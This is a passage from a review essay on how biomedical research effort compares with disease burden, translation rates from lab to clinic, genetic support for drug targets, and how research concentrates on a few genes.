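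To do this, they estimated a market for treatment. For each country, they multiplied the DALYs caused by a condition by the average income per person, and then added up the results. A disease that causes a million DALYs has a market of $40 billion in a country with an average income of $40,000, but only $2 billion in a country with an average income of $2,000.

Each additional $10 billion in market size was associated with 3.6% more articles, while each additional 10 million DALYs was associated with 5.1% fewer. The DALY result is less certain, with a margin of error from 10.7% fewer to 1.0% more. Evans and colleagues report in their abstract a significant negative relationship with burden for every type of article, but in their detailed results the relationship is significant at the usual 5% threshold only for clinical trials.

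The model includes both burden and market, so it compares diseases with equal markets. If one of them causes more DALYs, its victims must be poorer. Even a firm negative estimate for burden would therefore reflect the neglect of poor people's diseases, not researchers avoiding a disease because it does more harm. Most of this neglect comes from differences between broad categories, such as cancers and infections. When Evans and colleagues compared conditions within the same category, the effect of the market shrank to 1.3%, and the estimate for burden turned positive but was no longer distinguishable from zero.

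Within countries the pattern was different. An extra 10 million DALYs lost to a condition in one country was associated with about 74% more articles by that country's researchers, although the margin of error was wide. The same increase in global burden was associated with only 1% more. Evans and colleagues concluded that market forces were probably not the root cause of the imbalance. Researchers everywhere pay attention to local diseases, and most researchers live in rich countries, so each country's research can be fairly sensible while the world's total leaves large gaps. The same seems to hold for new drugs. Lichtenberg (2005) found that pharmaceutical innovation rose with a disease's burden in developed countries but not in developing ones.

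Yegros-Yegros and colleagues updated the comparison for 134 diseases, using their burden in 2010 and papers from 2010 to 2014. Diseases with a higher burden per person in rich countries, such as breast cancer and Alzheimer's disease, caused 13% of the world's DALYs and attracted 34% of papers. Diseases found almost exclusively in poorer countries, such as malaria and diarrheal diseases, caused 14% of DALYs and attracted 4% of papers. Per DALY, the first group received roughly ten times as many papers. This gap is large but much smaller than the 81-fold gap in the slogan, which concerned money, so the two are only roughly comparable.

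Geography explains much of the gap. High-income countries produced close to 80% of the papers and bore 10% of the disease burden. Only 3% of their papers were on diseases found almost exclusively in poorer countries, but these made up 58% of all papers on those diseases. Low-income countries devoted 36% of their papers to the same diseases but produced only 6% of the world's papers on them.

Yegros-Yegros and colleagues also looked at 23 large drug companies. As they expected, the companies followed the market, but public research had almost the same priorities. This is surprising if public funding is meant to support what companies neglect. The team suggests that industry influences university research by funding some of it. But their data would look similar if public and private researchers were independently following the health problems of rich countries.

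The evidence on publication incentives is mixed. Leading journals were slightly more likely to publish papers on the diseases of poorer countries. But papers on the diseases of rich countries were cited 18% more than expected, while papers on diseases found almost only in poorer countries were cited 16% less. Among papers written without foreign partners, this shortfall appeared only in middle-income countries. A researcher in China, India or Brazil may therefore gain recognition by working on diseases that matter less at home. This could help explain why upper-middle-income countries devoted 30% of their papers to rich-country diseases that made up 19% of their own burden. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues call this explanation "very speculative", partly because formal evaluation systems tend to reward journal prestige more than citations.

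### Two decades of papers and burden

All these studies describe one period or compare two. *Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden, and impact of US public funding withdrawal* (Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues, 2025) tracks the world's research year by year from 1999 to 2021. The study needed a crosswalk, a table that matches the categories of one dataset to those of another, because librarians label papers in PubMed with medical subject headings, while health statisticians use a different list of diseases. Earlier researchers usually linked the two through the diagnosis codes that hospitals use for billing, and lost many papers in the process.

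Schmallenbach and colleagues instead used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check whether each of 5,032 disease headings matched each of 180 causes of burden, about 900,000 pairs in all. Two cardiologists on the team matched the cardiovascular disease headings by hand to provide a standard. The model's matches were 86.1% accurate by heading, compared with 50.5% for the older method. Accuracy by article was higher, at 94.9% and 67.0%, because headings that appear on many articles were easier to match.

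For other diseases, the team checked whether articles in specialist journals were assigned to the right category. The model placed about 95% of them correctly, and the older method 73%. This check detects articles the crosswalk missed but not articles it wrongly included, so the team fully tested the classification only for cardiovascular research.

The final dataset had 6.7 million articles and 8.6 million links between articles and diseases, because an article can concern several diseases. Schmallenbach and colleagues grouped the diseases into 16 categories and calculated the divergence between shares of burden and shares of research for each year. Burden comes first in their formula, so diseases with a high burden and little research influence the result most. Over the whole period, cancers and neurological and digestive diseases had a larger share of research than of burden. Cardiovascular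 diseases, respiratory infections and disorders of mothers and newborns had a smaller share of research than of burden.

Divergence fell by about half between 1999 and 2019. It can fall because researchers move toward the diseases with the greatest burden, or because the burden moves toward the diseases they already study, so the fall alone does not show that science policy succeeded. To separate the two causes, Schmallenbach and colleagues recalculated the divergence twice, once with research shares held at their 1999 values and once with burden held at its 1999 values.

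For example, suppose three diseases receive 50%, 30% and 20% of research and cause 20%, 30% and 50% of the burden. The divergence is 0.27, and the second disease adds nothing to it because its two shares match. If the burdens later change to 40%, 30% and 30%, the divergence falls to 0.03 even though the research shares have stayed the same.

| Calculation | Research shares | Burden shares | Divergence |
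|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 50, 30, 20 | 20, 30, 50 | 0.27 |
| Later year | 50, 30, 20 | 40, 30, 30 | 0.03 |
| Later year, research held at first-year shares | 50, 30, 20 | 40, 30, 30 | 0.03 |
| Later year, burden held at first-year shares | 50, 30, 20 | 20, 30, 50 | 0.27 |

The fall is the same size when research is held fixed and disappears when burden is held fixed, so the change in burden accounts for all of it. If burden had stayed the same and researchers had instead shifted their effort to 40%, 30% and 30%, the fixed-burden result would have fallen to 0.12.

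The real data closely resembled the table. With research fixed at its 1999 shares, the divergence followed the observed path almost exactly, but it did not fall at all when burden was fixed instead. The share of papers on each disease had hardly changed over two decades.

The share of DALYs from respiratory infections, intestinal infections, nutritional deficiencies, and disorders of mothers and newborns fell by roughly 12 percentage points in total, while the share from cardiovascular diseases rose by about 4. Communicable diseases alone would have reduced the divergence by about 75% of its 1999 level, but noncommunicable diseases raised it by about 25%. Sub-Saharan Africa was the only region where researchers increased the share of their work on the first four groups, which are mostly local diseases.

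The test rules out a change in researchers' priorities as the reason the match improved, but it doesn't measure whether the research was useful. A disease with a constant share of a growing literature gets more papers every year. Past research may also have helped to reduce deaths from infections, in which case researchers deserve some credit for a fall in divergence that the test counts entirely as a change in burden.

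Researchers can change topics quickly when they have to. The disease category that includes COVID-19 went from 3% of research in 2019 to between 12% and 14% in 2020 and 2021, while its share of disease burden rose from about 8% to 16%. Schmallenbach and colleagues mention two common explanations for why research usually shifts slowly: scientists find it hard to switch topics, and training new ones takes years. The pandemic shows that research can shift quickly despite these obstacles, at least when funders offer a lot of money at once.

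Schmallenbach and colleagues also project that the divergence will rise from 0.18 in 2021 to 0.27 in 2050, because the decline in communicable diseases can't keep reducing it at the same rate. They estimate that the divergence would be 0.25 after five years, instead of 0.20, if the United States stopped funding research led from other countries. American money supported 41% of sub-Saharan-led papers on HIV and other sexually transmitted infections. These projections extend recent trends in a straight line and assume that no other funder replaces the American money, so they are much weaker evidence than the historical results.

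### What patients and clinicians want studied

Burden statistics can help identify which diseases need more research, but they don't show which questions about those diseases to study. In a 2000 study of knee osteoarthritis, patients and clinicians said they had little enthusiasm for more drug trials and wanted better evidence on physiotherapy, surgery and ways of coping. Most published studies, however, were about drugs. This finding helped inspire the James Lind Alliance, a British initiative that brings patients, carers and clinicians together to agree on research priorities for a condition.

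*Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research* (Crowe, Fenton and colleagues, 2015) describes the procedure. Organizers first survey patients, carers and clinicians about the questions they want answered, and remove any that reliable reviews have already settled. A public vote reduces the list to about 30. At a final workshop, small groups with changing membership rank the remaining questions, and the participants agree on a top ten. The asthma partnership gave high priority to breathing exercises, and a funder later paid for a randomized trial of them.

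Crowe and colleagues compared the priorities of the first 14 partnerships with random samples of clinical trials that recruited in Britain between 2003 and 2012. The table uses their corrected figures, which they published later in the same year as the original paper.

| Type of treatment | Patients' and clinicians' priorities | Non-commercial trials | Commercial trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, vaccines and biological products | 18% | 37% | 86% |
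| Surgery, radiotherapy, devices and diagnostics | 23% | 31% | 11% |
| Education, psychological and physical therapy, diet, care services and other | 59% | 32% | 3% |

Drugs made up twice as large a share of the treatments in non-commercial trials as of the treatments patients and clinicians wanted studied (the first two columns), a gap that drug companies' interest in testing drugs doesn't explain. Crowe and colleagues suggest that some questions never occur to researchers, and that a drug trial is usually easier to design and interpret than a trial of a psychological therapy or a care service. The second explanation is an example of the streetlight effect.

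But the partnerships and the trials covered different mixes of conditions. The 14 partnerships covered conditions such as tinnitus, eczema, stroke and pressure ulcers, and the only cancer was prostate cancer, while the trials covered every condition. If drugs play a larger role in treating cancer than in treating tinnitus, some of the gap comes from this difference. A fairer test would match each partnership with trials for the same condition, as the study of knee osteoarthritis did. Crowe and colleagues also point out that a registry of trials may miss research on non-drug treatments that uses methods other than trials.

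The priorities also differ from burden because they show what participants want studied next, not how much harm a disease does in total. Participants see only the questions that research has left open, so their answers depend on what researchers have already done. If companies have tested dozens of drugs for a condition, patients may reasonably put exercise first even if drugs are the more important treatment.

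The Alliance has run more than two hundred partnerships, according to *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland* (2026). Less is known about their effect on research. In *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?* (2020), Staley, Crowe and colleagues noted that few studies had examined how partnerships plan for the period after they agree on priorities.

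### Burden is not the same as opportunity

Many comparisons of research effort with disease burden assume that a disease should get research in proportion to the harm it does. *On the Unfairness of the ‘Fair-share Principle’ for Health Research* (2026) calls this the fair-share principle and notes that many researchers rely on it without saying so. *Tracking funding disparities in global health aid with machine learning* (2026) reports that HIV and other sexually transmitted infections received 34% of health aid in its data but caused 6% of the burden. It describes this gap without treating it as proof of a mistake. Donors may have good reasons to spend more on a contagious disease, because spending now also prevents later infections.

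The choice of burden measure matters more for individual diseases, as with depression, than for the overall pattern. Schmallenbach and colleagues repeated their analysis with deaths and with numbers of cases instead of DALYs. In each version, the divergence fell, but the fall disappeared when they held burden constant. Readers can therefore be fairly confident that research shares did not follow burden, but much less confident about which disease is the most neglected.

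A more serious objection is that some burden does not call for new research. Doctors already know how to prevent most deaths in childbirth, and the women who die often cannot reach the care they need. In *The relationship between publication volume of biomedical research and burden of disease*, Hagenaars, de Kruif and colleagues tried to count only the burden that existing knowledge cannot relieve. For each disease, they ranked countries from lowest to highest by age-adjusted burden per person and took the value a quarter of the way up the list. They treated this value as the best that current medicine can do, and any burden above it as a failure to apply what doctors already know.

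For diabetes, the adjusted burden ranged from 2.4 DALYs per thousand people in the United Kingdom to 48.5 in Mauritius, with a 25th percentile of 6.3. By this method, 48% of the world's diabetes burden needed new research. The share was 99.6% for depression, which is about equally common everywhere, and 2.2% for HIV.

The adjustment barely changed how closely burden matched research effort. The burden that needed research explained 43.1% of the variation in the number of papers, compared with 43.3% for total burden. Diabetes had about as much burden that needed research as back and neck pain, but twelve times as many papers. Differences in the need for new knowledge therefore do not explain the overall mismatch.

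It may still explain part of the neglect of particular diseases. Hagenaars and colleagues' figure for HIV implies that almost all of the burden of HIV would disappear if every country did as well as the healthier ones, and something similar may be true of diarrheal diseases. But the method is crude because countries differ in diet, climate and wealth, so some of the gap between Mauritius and the United Kingdom may have little to do with medical care. A cheap vaccine could also save lives in places where the best current treatment will not arrive for decades.

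Even where new knowledge is needed, it may be hard to find. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues found about ten times as many papers per DALY on the diseases of rich countries as on those found almost only in poorer ones. If attention should be proportional to importance times tractability, as under the earlier assumption about returns, that division would be right only if research on the first group were about ten times as tractable. To justify NIH spending on AIDS and depression in 2006, AIDS research would have to be about 68 times as tractable as depression research. A defender of these budgets could argue that AIDS research has been extraordinarily productive, but would need evidence of a difference that large.

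Time lags are another possible explanation, since a study takes years to plan, fund and publish. Schmallenbach and colleagues compared the burden in each year with research ten years later and found no sign of a delayed response. Because their data end in 2021, this test covers only burdens up to 2011 and cannot detect slower responses. Researchers might also be preparing for the diseases of an older population. Gillum and colleagues checked this with projections of burden for 2015 and 2030, which matched NIH funding no better than current burden did.

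Basic science raises a different problem, because its benefits often appear far from where funders expected. Varmus gave the example of AIDS drugs, which grew out of much earlier cancer research on retroviruses in chickens, mice and other animals. Sampat, in *Taking Stock*, reviews a study that traced NIH grants to later patents by private companies. The study found that an extra $10 million in funding led to about 2.3 more patents, with roughly half of the effect in diseases outside the funding institute's main area. Money that the NIH records under cancer may therefore help people with other diseases.

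These comparisons leave out much basic research. Nomura, Yoneoka and colleagues (2020), in *Limited alignment of publicly competitive disease funding with disease burden in Japan*, could link only 49.5% of Japan's competitive health research funding to specific diseases. Musculoskeletal disorders received 1.0% of that funding but caused 11.9% of the disease burden. The real imbalance could be larger or smaller, depending on which patients eventually benefit from the rest of the research.

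If spillovers explained why research did not follow disease burden, clinical research should have followed it more closely than basic research, because clinical studies usually target a particular disease. Schmallenbach and colleagues compared basic, applied and clinical papers and found no difference in how they responded to burden. Late-stage trials sponsored by industry, which are among the research furthest from basic science, diverged from burden even more than other work. Spillovers are a good reason not to draw strong conclusions from one disease's budget, but they do not explain the general pattern.

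The last difficulty is that a funder has to decide where to put the next grant, and a disease's total burden does not show how much that grant would achieve. Even if a disease has an enormous burden and few papers, one more grant can bring little return because few scientists have the training or equipment to use it well. Varmus made this point when he told Congress that money alone cannot buy progress. The return may be much higher for a funder willing to pay for training and laboratories first and wait ten years for results. Hagenaars and colleagues estimated that 18 diseases, which together caused half of the burden that needed new research, deserved at least twice as many papers, but they could not say how many DALYs those papers would prevent.

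## Tracking how much laboratory research reaches patients, from 2003

Disease burden shows how much a solution would be worth, but not how often research leads to one. Researchers measure the translation rate, the share of findings that reach practical use, by taking a fixed set of laboratory findings and checking what happened to each one.

An earlier approach started with medical successes and traced the research behind them. In 1976, Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps reported that 40% of the research articles essential to later clinical advances had no clinical aim. *Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?* describes a later check by Grant and colleagues, who called the original method "not repeatable, reliable, or valid" and put the share of basic research between 2% and 21%. Even a reliable version of this approach could not show what share of research reaches patients,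 because it leaves out research that led to no medical advance.

### How a cohort study works

A cohort study starts with a rule for choosing findings, such as including every paper from certain journals and years that promised a new treatment. The rule should not depend on what happened to the findings afterward. The investigator then defines stages of use. In medicine, these are usually a first study in humans, a randomized trial (which assigns patients to treatments by chance) and approval by a regulator. In alignment research, the last stage could be adoption by an AI developer. Finally, the investigator records how far each finding had advanced by a cutoff date.

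Recent findings complicate the count because those that have not yet reached a trial may still do so. Suppose 50 findings are 20 years old and 50 are five years old. In each group, 10 findings reached a trial within five years, and another 10 of the older findings did so later. A simple count gives 30 out of 100, which is too low. One remedy is to count only the older findings, which gives 20 out of 50, or 40%.

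A Kaplan–Meier analysis, a standard method in studies of patient survival, includes the recent findings for as long as their records last. In the first five years, 20 of the 100 findings reach a trial and 80% do not. Of the 40 older findings that have not reached a trial by then, 10 do so later and 75% do not. Multiplying 80% by 75% gives 60% that have not reached a trial after 20 years, so the translation rate is again 40%. The calculation assumes that the recent findings will go on to reach trials at the same rate as the older ones did.

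A short follow-up period can make a field look unproductive. Lindl and colleagues followed 51 applications for permission to experiment on animals and found very little clinical use of the results within ten years. *Animal to human translation* (2019), a review of such studies, warns that ten years may be too short because new treatments take a long time to develop.

### What became of promising findings

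In *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis (2003) searched six leading journals, including *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, for papers from 1979 to 1983 that clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease, and found 101. By October 2002, 27 of the promised technologies had reached a published randomized trial, and 19 had at least one trial with a favorable result. Five were licensed for clinical use, but doctors used only one widely. Technologies with no published human study after 10 to 12 years were unlikely to get one later.

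Findings moved to human testing about eight times as fast when the original paper had an author from industry, with a margin of error from three to 19 times. Ioannidis (2004), in *Materializing research promises*, suggests that companies mostly develop research they have been involved in from the start and seldom pick up ideas from independent academics. If so, some good academic findings may have gone no further because no company had a stake in them. But companies may also have joined the projects that were already closest to a product, and the cohort data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

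Hackam and Redelmeier (2006) followed animal studies of treatments that seven leading journals had published between 1980 and 2000 and that had each been cited more than 500 times. Knight (2012) reports in *Bias During the Evaluation of Animal Studies?* that, by May 2006, randomized trials in humans had confirmed 28 of the 76 studies and contradicted 14, while 34 had no such trial. Trials had therefore confirmed 37% of all the studies, but 67% of those tested in patients. Knight, a critic of animal experiments, argues that a trial is often missing because of worries about safety or effectiveness. A trial can also be missing because too little time had passed, since the newest studies were only about six years old.

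Van der Worp, Howells and colleagues (2010) report in *Can Animal Models of Disease Reliably Inform Human Studies?* that about a tenth of the treatments were later approved. They expect less-cited animal research to do worse. Choosing studies by citations may also inflate the rate because an animal study gains citations when a trial based on it succeeds.

Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024) studied a larger cohort in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation*. They took 367 treatments for 54 diseases from 122 systematic reviews, then looked up each treatment's first animal study, first human study, first randomized trial and any approval. Of the 281 treatments first studied in animals more than ten years earlier, half had reached a human study, 40% a randomized trial and 5% approval. Including the newer treatments lowers these figures to 45%, 36% and 4%.

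| Starting set | Number | Reached a randomized trial | Had a favorable trial | Won a license or approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers promising a treatment, 1979–1983 (Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues) | 101 | 27% | 19% | 5% |
| Highly cited animal studies, 1980–2000 (Hackam and Redelmeier) | 76 | 55% | 37% | about 10% |
| Treatments tested in animals, with over ten years of follow-up (Ineichen and colleagues) | 281 | 40% | not reported | 5% |

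The 5% figure depends on the mix of diseases. Treatments for circulatory diseases, including stroke, make up 166 of the 281, and only about 1% of them gained approval, which implies a rate of about 10% for all the other treatments. The rate was 20% for cancer and zero for mental disorders, though these groups had only 15 and 16 treatments. Ineichen and colleagues warn that their choice of treatments probably biases the rates, because researchers may be more likely to review translation in fields that have had some success.

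Treatments that advanced took a median of five years to reach a human study, seven to reach a randomized trial and ten to be approved. These medians leave out treatments that had not yet advanced, so they understate how long a new treatment is likely to take. In 31% of cases, the first published animal experiment appeared after the first clinical study, so that experiment could not have been the reason for testing the treatment in people.

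Ineichen and colleagues also report 86% "concordance" between animal and human results. For each of 62 treatments, they compared the share of animal studies with positive results to the share of clinical studies with positive results, and the combined ratio was 0.86. This does not mean that 86% of the treatments that worked in animals also worked in people, because a treatment that did better in animals and another that did better in people could average out to a ratio near 1. Across the 62 treatments, 79% of animal studies were positive, compared with 62% of clinical studies and 50% of randomized trials.

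The definition of success can change a translation rate as much as the choice of findings to track. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (2026) examined 1,257 studies of treatments for acute injuries in small rodents, 20% of which had led to human trials. Of 83 drug treatments that reached human trials, three (3.6%) became new drugs approved for the injury studied. Another four succeeded with caveats, and 29, such as statins, had approval for a different condition. Counting these as successes too raises the rate to 43%.

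### Faster measures based on citations

Cohort studies produce results too late for most funding decisions. *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* (Weber, 2013) cites an estimate that successful treatments take a median of 24 years to get from initial discovery to the first highly cited human study. Weber instead used the medical subject headings of papers in PubMed to measure how close research is to medicine.

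Weber sorted 20 million papers by whether they concerned animals, humans, or cells and molecules, and put these three subjects at the corners of a triangle. A paper on both animals and cells lies halfway between those two corners, and a paper on all three lies in the center. A field's position is the average position of its papers. Research on brown fat, for example, was mostly about animals until the late 1990s, but moved toward the human corner as scientists found that adult humans have the tissue too.

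Weber also traced citations forward from each paper to the first paper that was only about humans. Cell and molecular papers were about three citation steps away from one on average. Animal papers took the longest to reach one, at an average of 10.4 years. These averages cover only the papers that reached a human-only paper, which were 38% of the cell and molecular papers and 20% of the animal papers.

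The triangle measures movement toward research on humans, which is still far from a working treatment. *Classifying publications from the clinical and translational science award program* (2016) criticizes it for putting all human research in one category, whether the research concerns patients in a clinic or the health of a whole population. About 19% of papers fit nowhere on the triangle. The citation data were incomplete because they came only from papers in a free archive, which held 4.9% of the human papers and 17.1% of the cell and molecular papers. Weber acknowledges that a fuller database might show shorter routes.

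In *Predicting translational progress in biomedical research* (2019), Hutchins, Davis and colleagues adapted the triangle to predict whether a clinical trial or guideline would eventually cite a paper. Their Approximate Potential to Translate score uses 22 inputs: the paper's citation rate, six measures of its subject matter, and 15 statistics about the subject matter of the papers that cite it. They trained a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, on 100,000 papers and tested it on another 100,000. The score places each paper in one of five bands, from less than a 5% chance of a clinical citation to more than 95%.

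With two years of citations, the predictions were 84% accurate, but high accuracy is easy to reach because most papers never receive a clinical citation. Only 25% of papers from 1995 had one after 20 years, so always predicting "no" would have been correct for 75% of them. The F1 score is more informative because it combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of clinically cited papers that the model finds. It was 0.56. If the two shares were equal, 44% of the positive predictions would be wrong and the model would miss 44% of the clinically cited papers.

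With more citation data, the F1 score rose to 0.68. Predictions from 985 expert ratings of the same papers scored 0.52, but the experts had answered a different question, about how likely the results were to improve human health.

A clinical citation is also weak evidence that a treatment works. Trials that cited papers in the top band were only about 5% more likely to report positive results or lead to the next phase than trials that cited papers in the bottom band. The score can miss important science. Four papers from 1984 on the body's daily rhythms led to a Nobel Prize in 2017, but all four were in the bottom band, and no trial or guideline had cited them.

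A more basic flaw for detecting attention bias is that the score depends on how much attention a paper has already received. Citation rate was the most important input, and a version that used only the paper's subject matter had an F1 score of 0.36. Useful work on a neglected topic will tend to score low, so a funder who chose topics by score would send more money to already popular topics.

Models trained on the text of papers depend less on citations. *Deep forecasting of translational impact in medical research* (2022) used titles, abstracts and publication details from 43.3 million papers to predict which ones would appear in patents, guidelines or policy documents. Citations alone were only moderately predictive, and the fuller models did much better. But these models still learn from the topics that reached guidelines in the past, so they may also underrate topics that nobody developed.

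### Why a rate needs a comparison

Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from the 5% approval rate. According to *The 5% Problem* (2026), a review of works that cite Ineichen and colleagues, some defend animal experiments as indispensable in certain areas, while others take the rate as proof that the whole approach has failed. The rate alone can't show who is right, because nobody knows what it would have been without animal experiments. Ineichen and colleagues suggest comparing it with the rate for medical devices, whose developers rarely use animals. If devices fail about as often, animal experiments are probably not the main cause of the low rate.

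The same problem arises when a low rate is used as evidence of attention bias. A field may have chosen the right problems and studied them badly. *Prof Benchie and Dr Athena* describes a check of 290 conference abstracts on emergency medicine research in animals and cell lines. Studies with neither randomization nor blinding had about five times the odds of reporting a significant result as studies with both. Van der Worp and colleagues report that failure to publish disappointing results in stroke research overstated how well treatments worked in animals by 30%. Experiments can also be unrealistic. In studies of cardiac arrest, animals typically received drugs after about 9.5 minutes, compared with about 19.4 minutes for patients.

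Hard problems also lower the rate at which laboratory research reaches patients. *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales* (2026) attributes about half of drug failures to lack of effectiveness and a quarter to lack of safety. Developers who find that a drug is toxic learn something about the drug, but the finding doesn't show that they should have studied another disease.

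A low translation rate is sometimes desirable. A project that costs $1 million and has a 5% chance of being worth $100 million returns an average of $5 for every dollar spent. A project that costs the same and has a 50% chance of being worth $4 million returns an average of only $2. A funder who wanted a high translation rate would choose the second project. A field that succeeds nearly every time may therefore be concentrating on easy problems.

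To find attention bias, an investigator has to compare success rates across topics. If projects on a neglected topic succeed as often as projects on a popular one, with similar costs and benefits, the field has a reason to move some effort to the neglected one. But the few projects on a neglected topic may be its most promising ones, and the next project would then do worse than their average.

*Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) describes one such comparison, a study of 1,026 stroke treatments tested in animals. The treatments that went on to human testing had reduced brain damage in animals by about as much as those that did not. Ioannidis concludes that researchers did not select treatments rationally. They might have had other good reasons for their choices, such as safety, but they clearly did not just pick the treatments with the best animal results. The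 translation rate could not have shown this, because it contains no information about the treatments that researchers did not test in humans.

Citations can be used to compare methods in a similar way. *The Contribution of Rat Studies to Current Knowledge of Major Depressive Disorder* found that 9.1% of citations to rat studies came from human medical papers. *Are in vitro and in silico approaches used appropriately* found that the share was close to 40% for both cell and computer studies of depression. The gap suggests that rat research has less direct influence on medicine. However, the second analysis covered only 67 papers, and rat studies may influence medicine indirectly through other animal research.

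### Drugs with and without genetic support

The most informative comparison so far is between drugs with and without support from human genetics. If people who inherit a less active version of a gene rarely get a certain disease, a drug that blocks the gene's protein might prevent or treat the disease. This evidence comes from patients' DNA, so it is largely independent of the laboratory work on the drug.

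Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, tested whether it predicts success. They took 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease from a commercial database of drug development. They counted a pair as supported if geneticists had linked the target's gene to the same disease or a very similar trait, which was true of 7.3% of pairs. For each phase of development, they calculated

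relative success = (X₁ ÷ N₁) ÷ (X₀ ÷ N₀)

where N₁ is the number of supported pairs that reached the phase and X₁ is the number that advanced beyond it. N₀ and X₀ are the same counts for unsupported pairs. If 26 of 100 supported pairs and 100 of 1,000 unsupported pairs advance, the relative success is 2.6.

That was also the actual result for the whole path from first human trials to the market. The advantage was generally largest in the second and third phases, which test whether a drug works, as one would expect if genetic evidence helps identify the causes of disease. Relative success was above 2 in 11 of 17 areas of medicine, and reached 3.7 when the genetic evidence came from a database of mostly single-gene disorders.

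Drug developers nevertheless put most of their effort into diseases for which their targets lack genetic support. Minikel and colleagues looked at 1,147 targets that had reached human trials for some disease and had genetic support for at least one. Developers had tried only a third of these targets against a supported disease, and they had put 17 times as much effort into unsupported diseases as into supported ones. There is little sign of change. Genetic support exists for 4.8% of the target-disease pairs now in human trials, compared with 4.2% of those that developers have abandoned.

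The 17-to-1 ratio exaggerates the neglect, because far more pairs lack genetic support than have it. Of all possible pairs of genes and diseases, 0.69% have genetic support, compared with 6.9% of the pairs that reached human trials. By that measure, developers favored supported pairs by a factor of ten. Geneticists also found most of the evidence after developers had made their choices. Programs that began with a genetic discovery took an average of 13 years to reach a first trial, so much of the recent evidence may be too new to have influenced drug development.

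The higher success rate also applies only to drugs that have reached human trials, so it doesn't mean that a newly discovered gene is likely to lead to a drug. For type 2 diabetes, drugs on the market target four of 19 genes linked to single-gene forms of the disease. Among genes known only from genome-wide studies, they target about one in 200 of those found before 2020 and one in 300 of those found since. Some of the proteins these genes encode are also hard to reach with a drug.

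Another concern is that successful drugs may prompt genetic research on their targets, in which case the success comes before the evidence. *Human genetics as a model for target validation* raises this possibility for an earlier study that found a twofold advantage for targets with genetic support. It notes that the advantage was still 1.8-fold in genome-wide studies, which existing knowledge about a target is unlikely to influence. *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* (King, Davis and Degner, 2019) tested whether genetic evidence predicted later successes and found that it did for single-gene disorders. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* argues that the benefit of choosing targets by their genetics remains unclear, because the earlier analyses did not separate out programs that had started from genetic evidence.

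According to *ct-validation* (2026), the estimate of 2.6 is also hard to check because it depends on proprietary data. That paper offers open software for repeating the analysis with other sources.

The evidence that genetic support predicts success is fairly strong, but it is less clear how much more effort should go to supported targets. Minikel and colleagues calculated relative success only for diseases with enough genetic findings, and the advantage tended to be larger in areas of medicine with more such findings. A disease that geneticists have ignored has no supported targets, so this method cannot show what has been lost by neglecting it.

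## Measuring how publications concentrate on a few genes, from 2003

A translation study can only follow findings that exist, so it misses topics nobody has worked on. A concentration study can include those topics if there is a complete list, as there is for human genes. *A wealth of discovery built on the Human Genome Project* (Gates, Gysi and colleagues, 2021) reports that the list of protein-coding genes levelled out at about 20,000 in the mid-2000s. Many scientists had once expected the genome to contain about 100,000 genes.

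In 2003, Robert Hoffmann and Alfonso Valencia did one of the first studies of attention to genes, tracking how often the biomedical literature mentioned individual genes over time. A count published in 2007 used Entrez Gene, an American database that links genes to papers. Of the 40,822 human genes it listed, 16,346 (40%) had no linked paper. But the database had about twice as many entries as there are protein-coding genes, so 40% is a poor estimate of the share of protein-coding genes that were unstudied.

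In 2011 Aled Edwards and colleagues examined whether the genome sequence had changed which proteins researchers study. BioWorld's *Risk averse funding, lack of tools slow research progress* reported their finding that more than 75% of research on human proteins still dealt with the 10% that were known before the genome was mapped. Their evidence came from a few protein families. *The human genome and drug discovery after a decade*, the longer version of their article, covers the roughly 500 human kinases, enzymes that regulate other proteins. The 50 kinases with the most papers in 2002 accounted for 84% of all kinase papers up to that year, 77% of new ones from 2003 to 2008, and 74% in 2009. The 300 least-studied kinases accounted for 5% in 2009. Among the 48 nuclear receptors, which respond to hormones and similar molecules, the top six accounted for 71% of papers in 1999 and 72% in 2009.

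These figures measure how long the same proteins stay popular, not how unevenly attention is spread. The ranking of kinases is fixed at 2002, so if another kinase becomes as dominant as the early leaders, their share falls even though attention is no more evenly spread. The Gini coefficient measures unevenness but doesn't show whether the same genes stay popular, so it would be unchanged if the most and least popular genes swapped places.

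### Annotations, and the genes without any

Haynes and colleagues counted annotations instead of papers. An annotation is a database entry that records something known about a gene's function, such as its role in cell division. The team suspected a cycle in which researchers use annotations to choose which genes to study, and so produce more annotations for genes that already have many.

Haynes and colleagues measured the rise in the Gini coefficient, from 0.25 in 2001 to 0.47 in 2017, using the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary of gene functions. They chose the Gini coefficient for their main results because it rose the least of the eight inequality measures they tried. In other databases, the coefficient was 0.33 for Reactome, which covers biological pathways, 0.70 for links between genes and drugs, and 0.82 for papers linking genes to diseases. Among 12 other organisms, inequality rose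 in some, including mice and rats, and fell in others.

To explain the human trend, they ran simulations that started from the first release of the database and distributed each later batch of annotations according to different rules. One rule gave every gene the same number of new annotations. Another gave each gene new annotations in proportion to its initial share, and others used the square or cube of that share, which more strongly favors the genes that started with the most annotations.

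By simple arithmetic, adding the same number of annotations to every gene on a fixed list would have lowered the Gini coefficient from 0.25 to about 0.04, because the differences between genes would have stayed the same while the average rose from 3.3 annotations per gene to 19. Adding annotations in proportion to each gene's existing count would have kept the coefficient at 0.25. The actual path most closely matched the rules that increasingly favored the most-annotated genes, and Haynes and colleagues concluded that the rich were getting richer.

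But the real list of annotated genes nearly doubled, and adding newly annotated genes can raise a Gini coefficient that excludes unannotated ones, even when researchers don't favor the genes with the most annotations. Suppose ten genes have ten annotations each and ten others have none. The coefficient among the annotated genes is 0. If researchers then give each of the other ten genes its first annotation and add none to the original ten, the coefficient rises to 0.41. When calculated across all 20 genes, it falls from 0.50 to 0.41.

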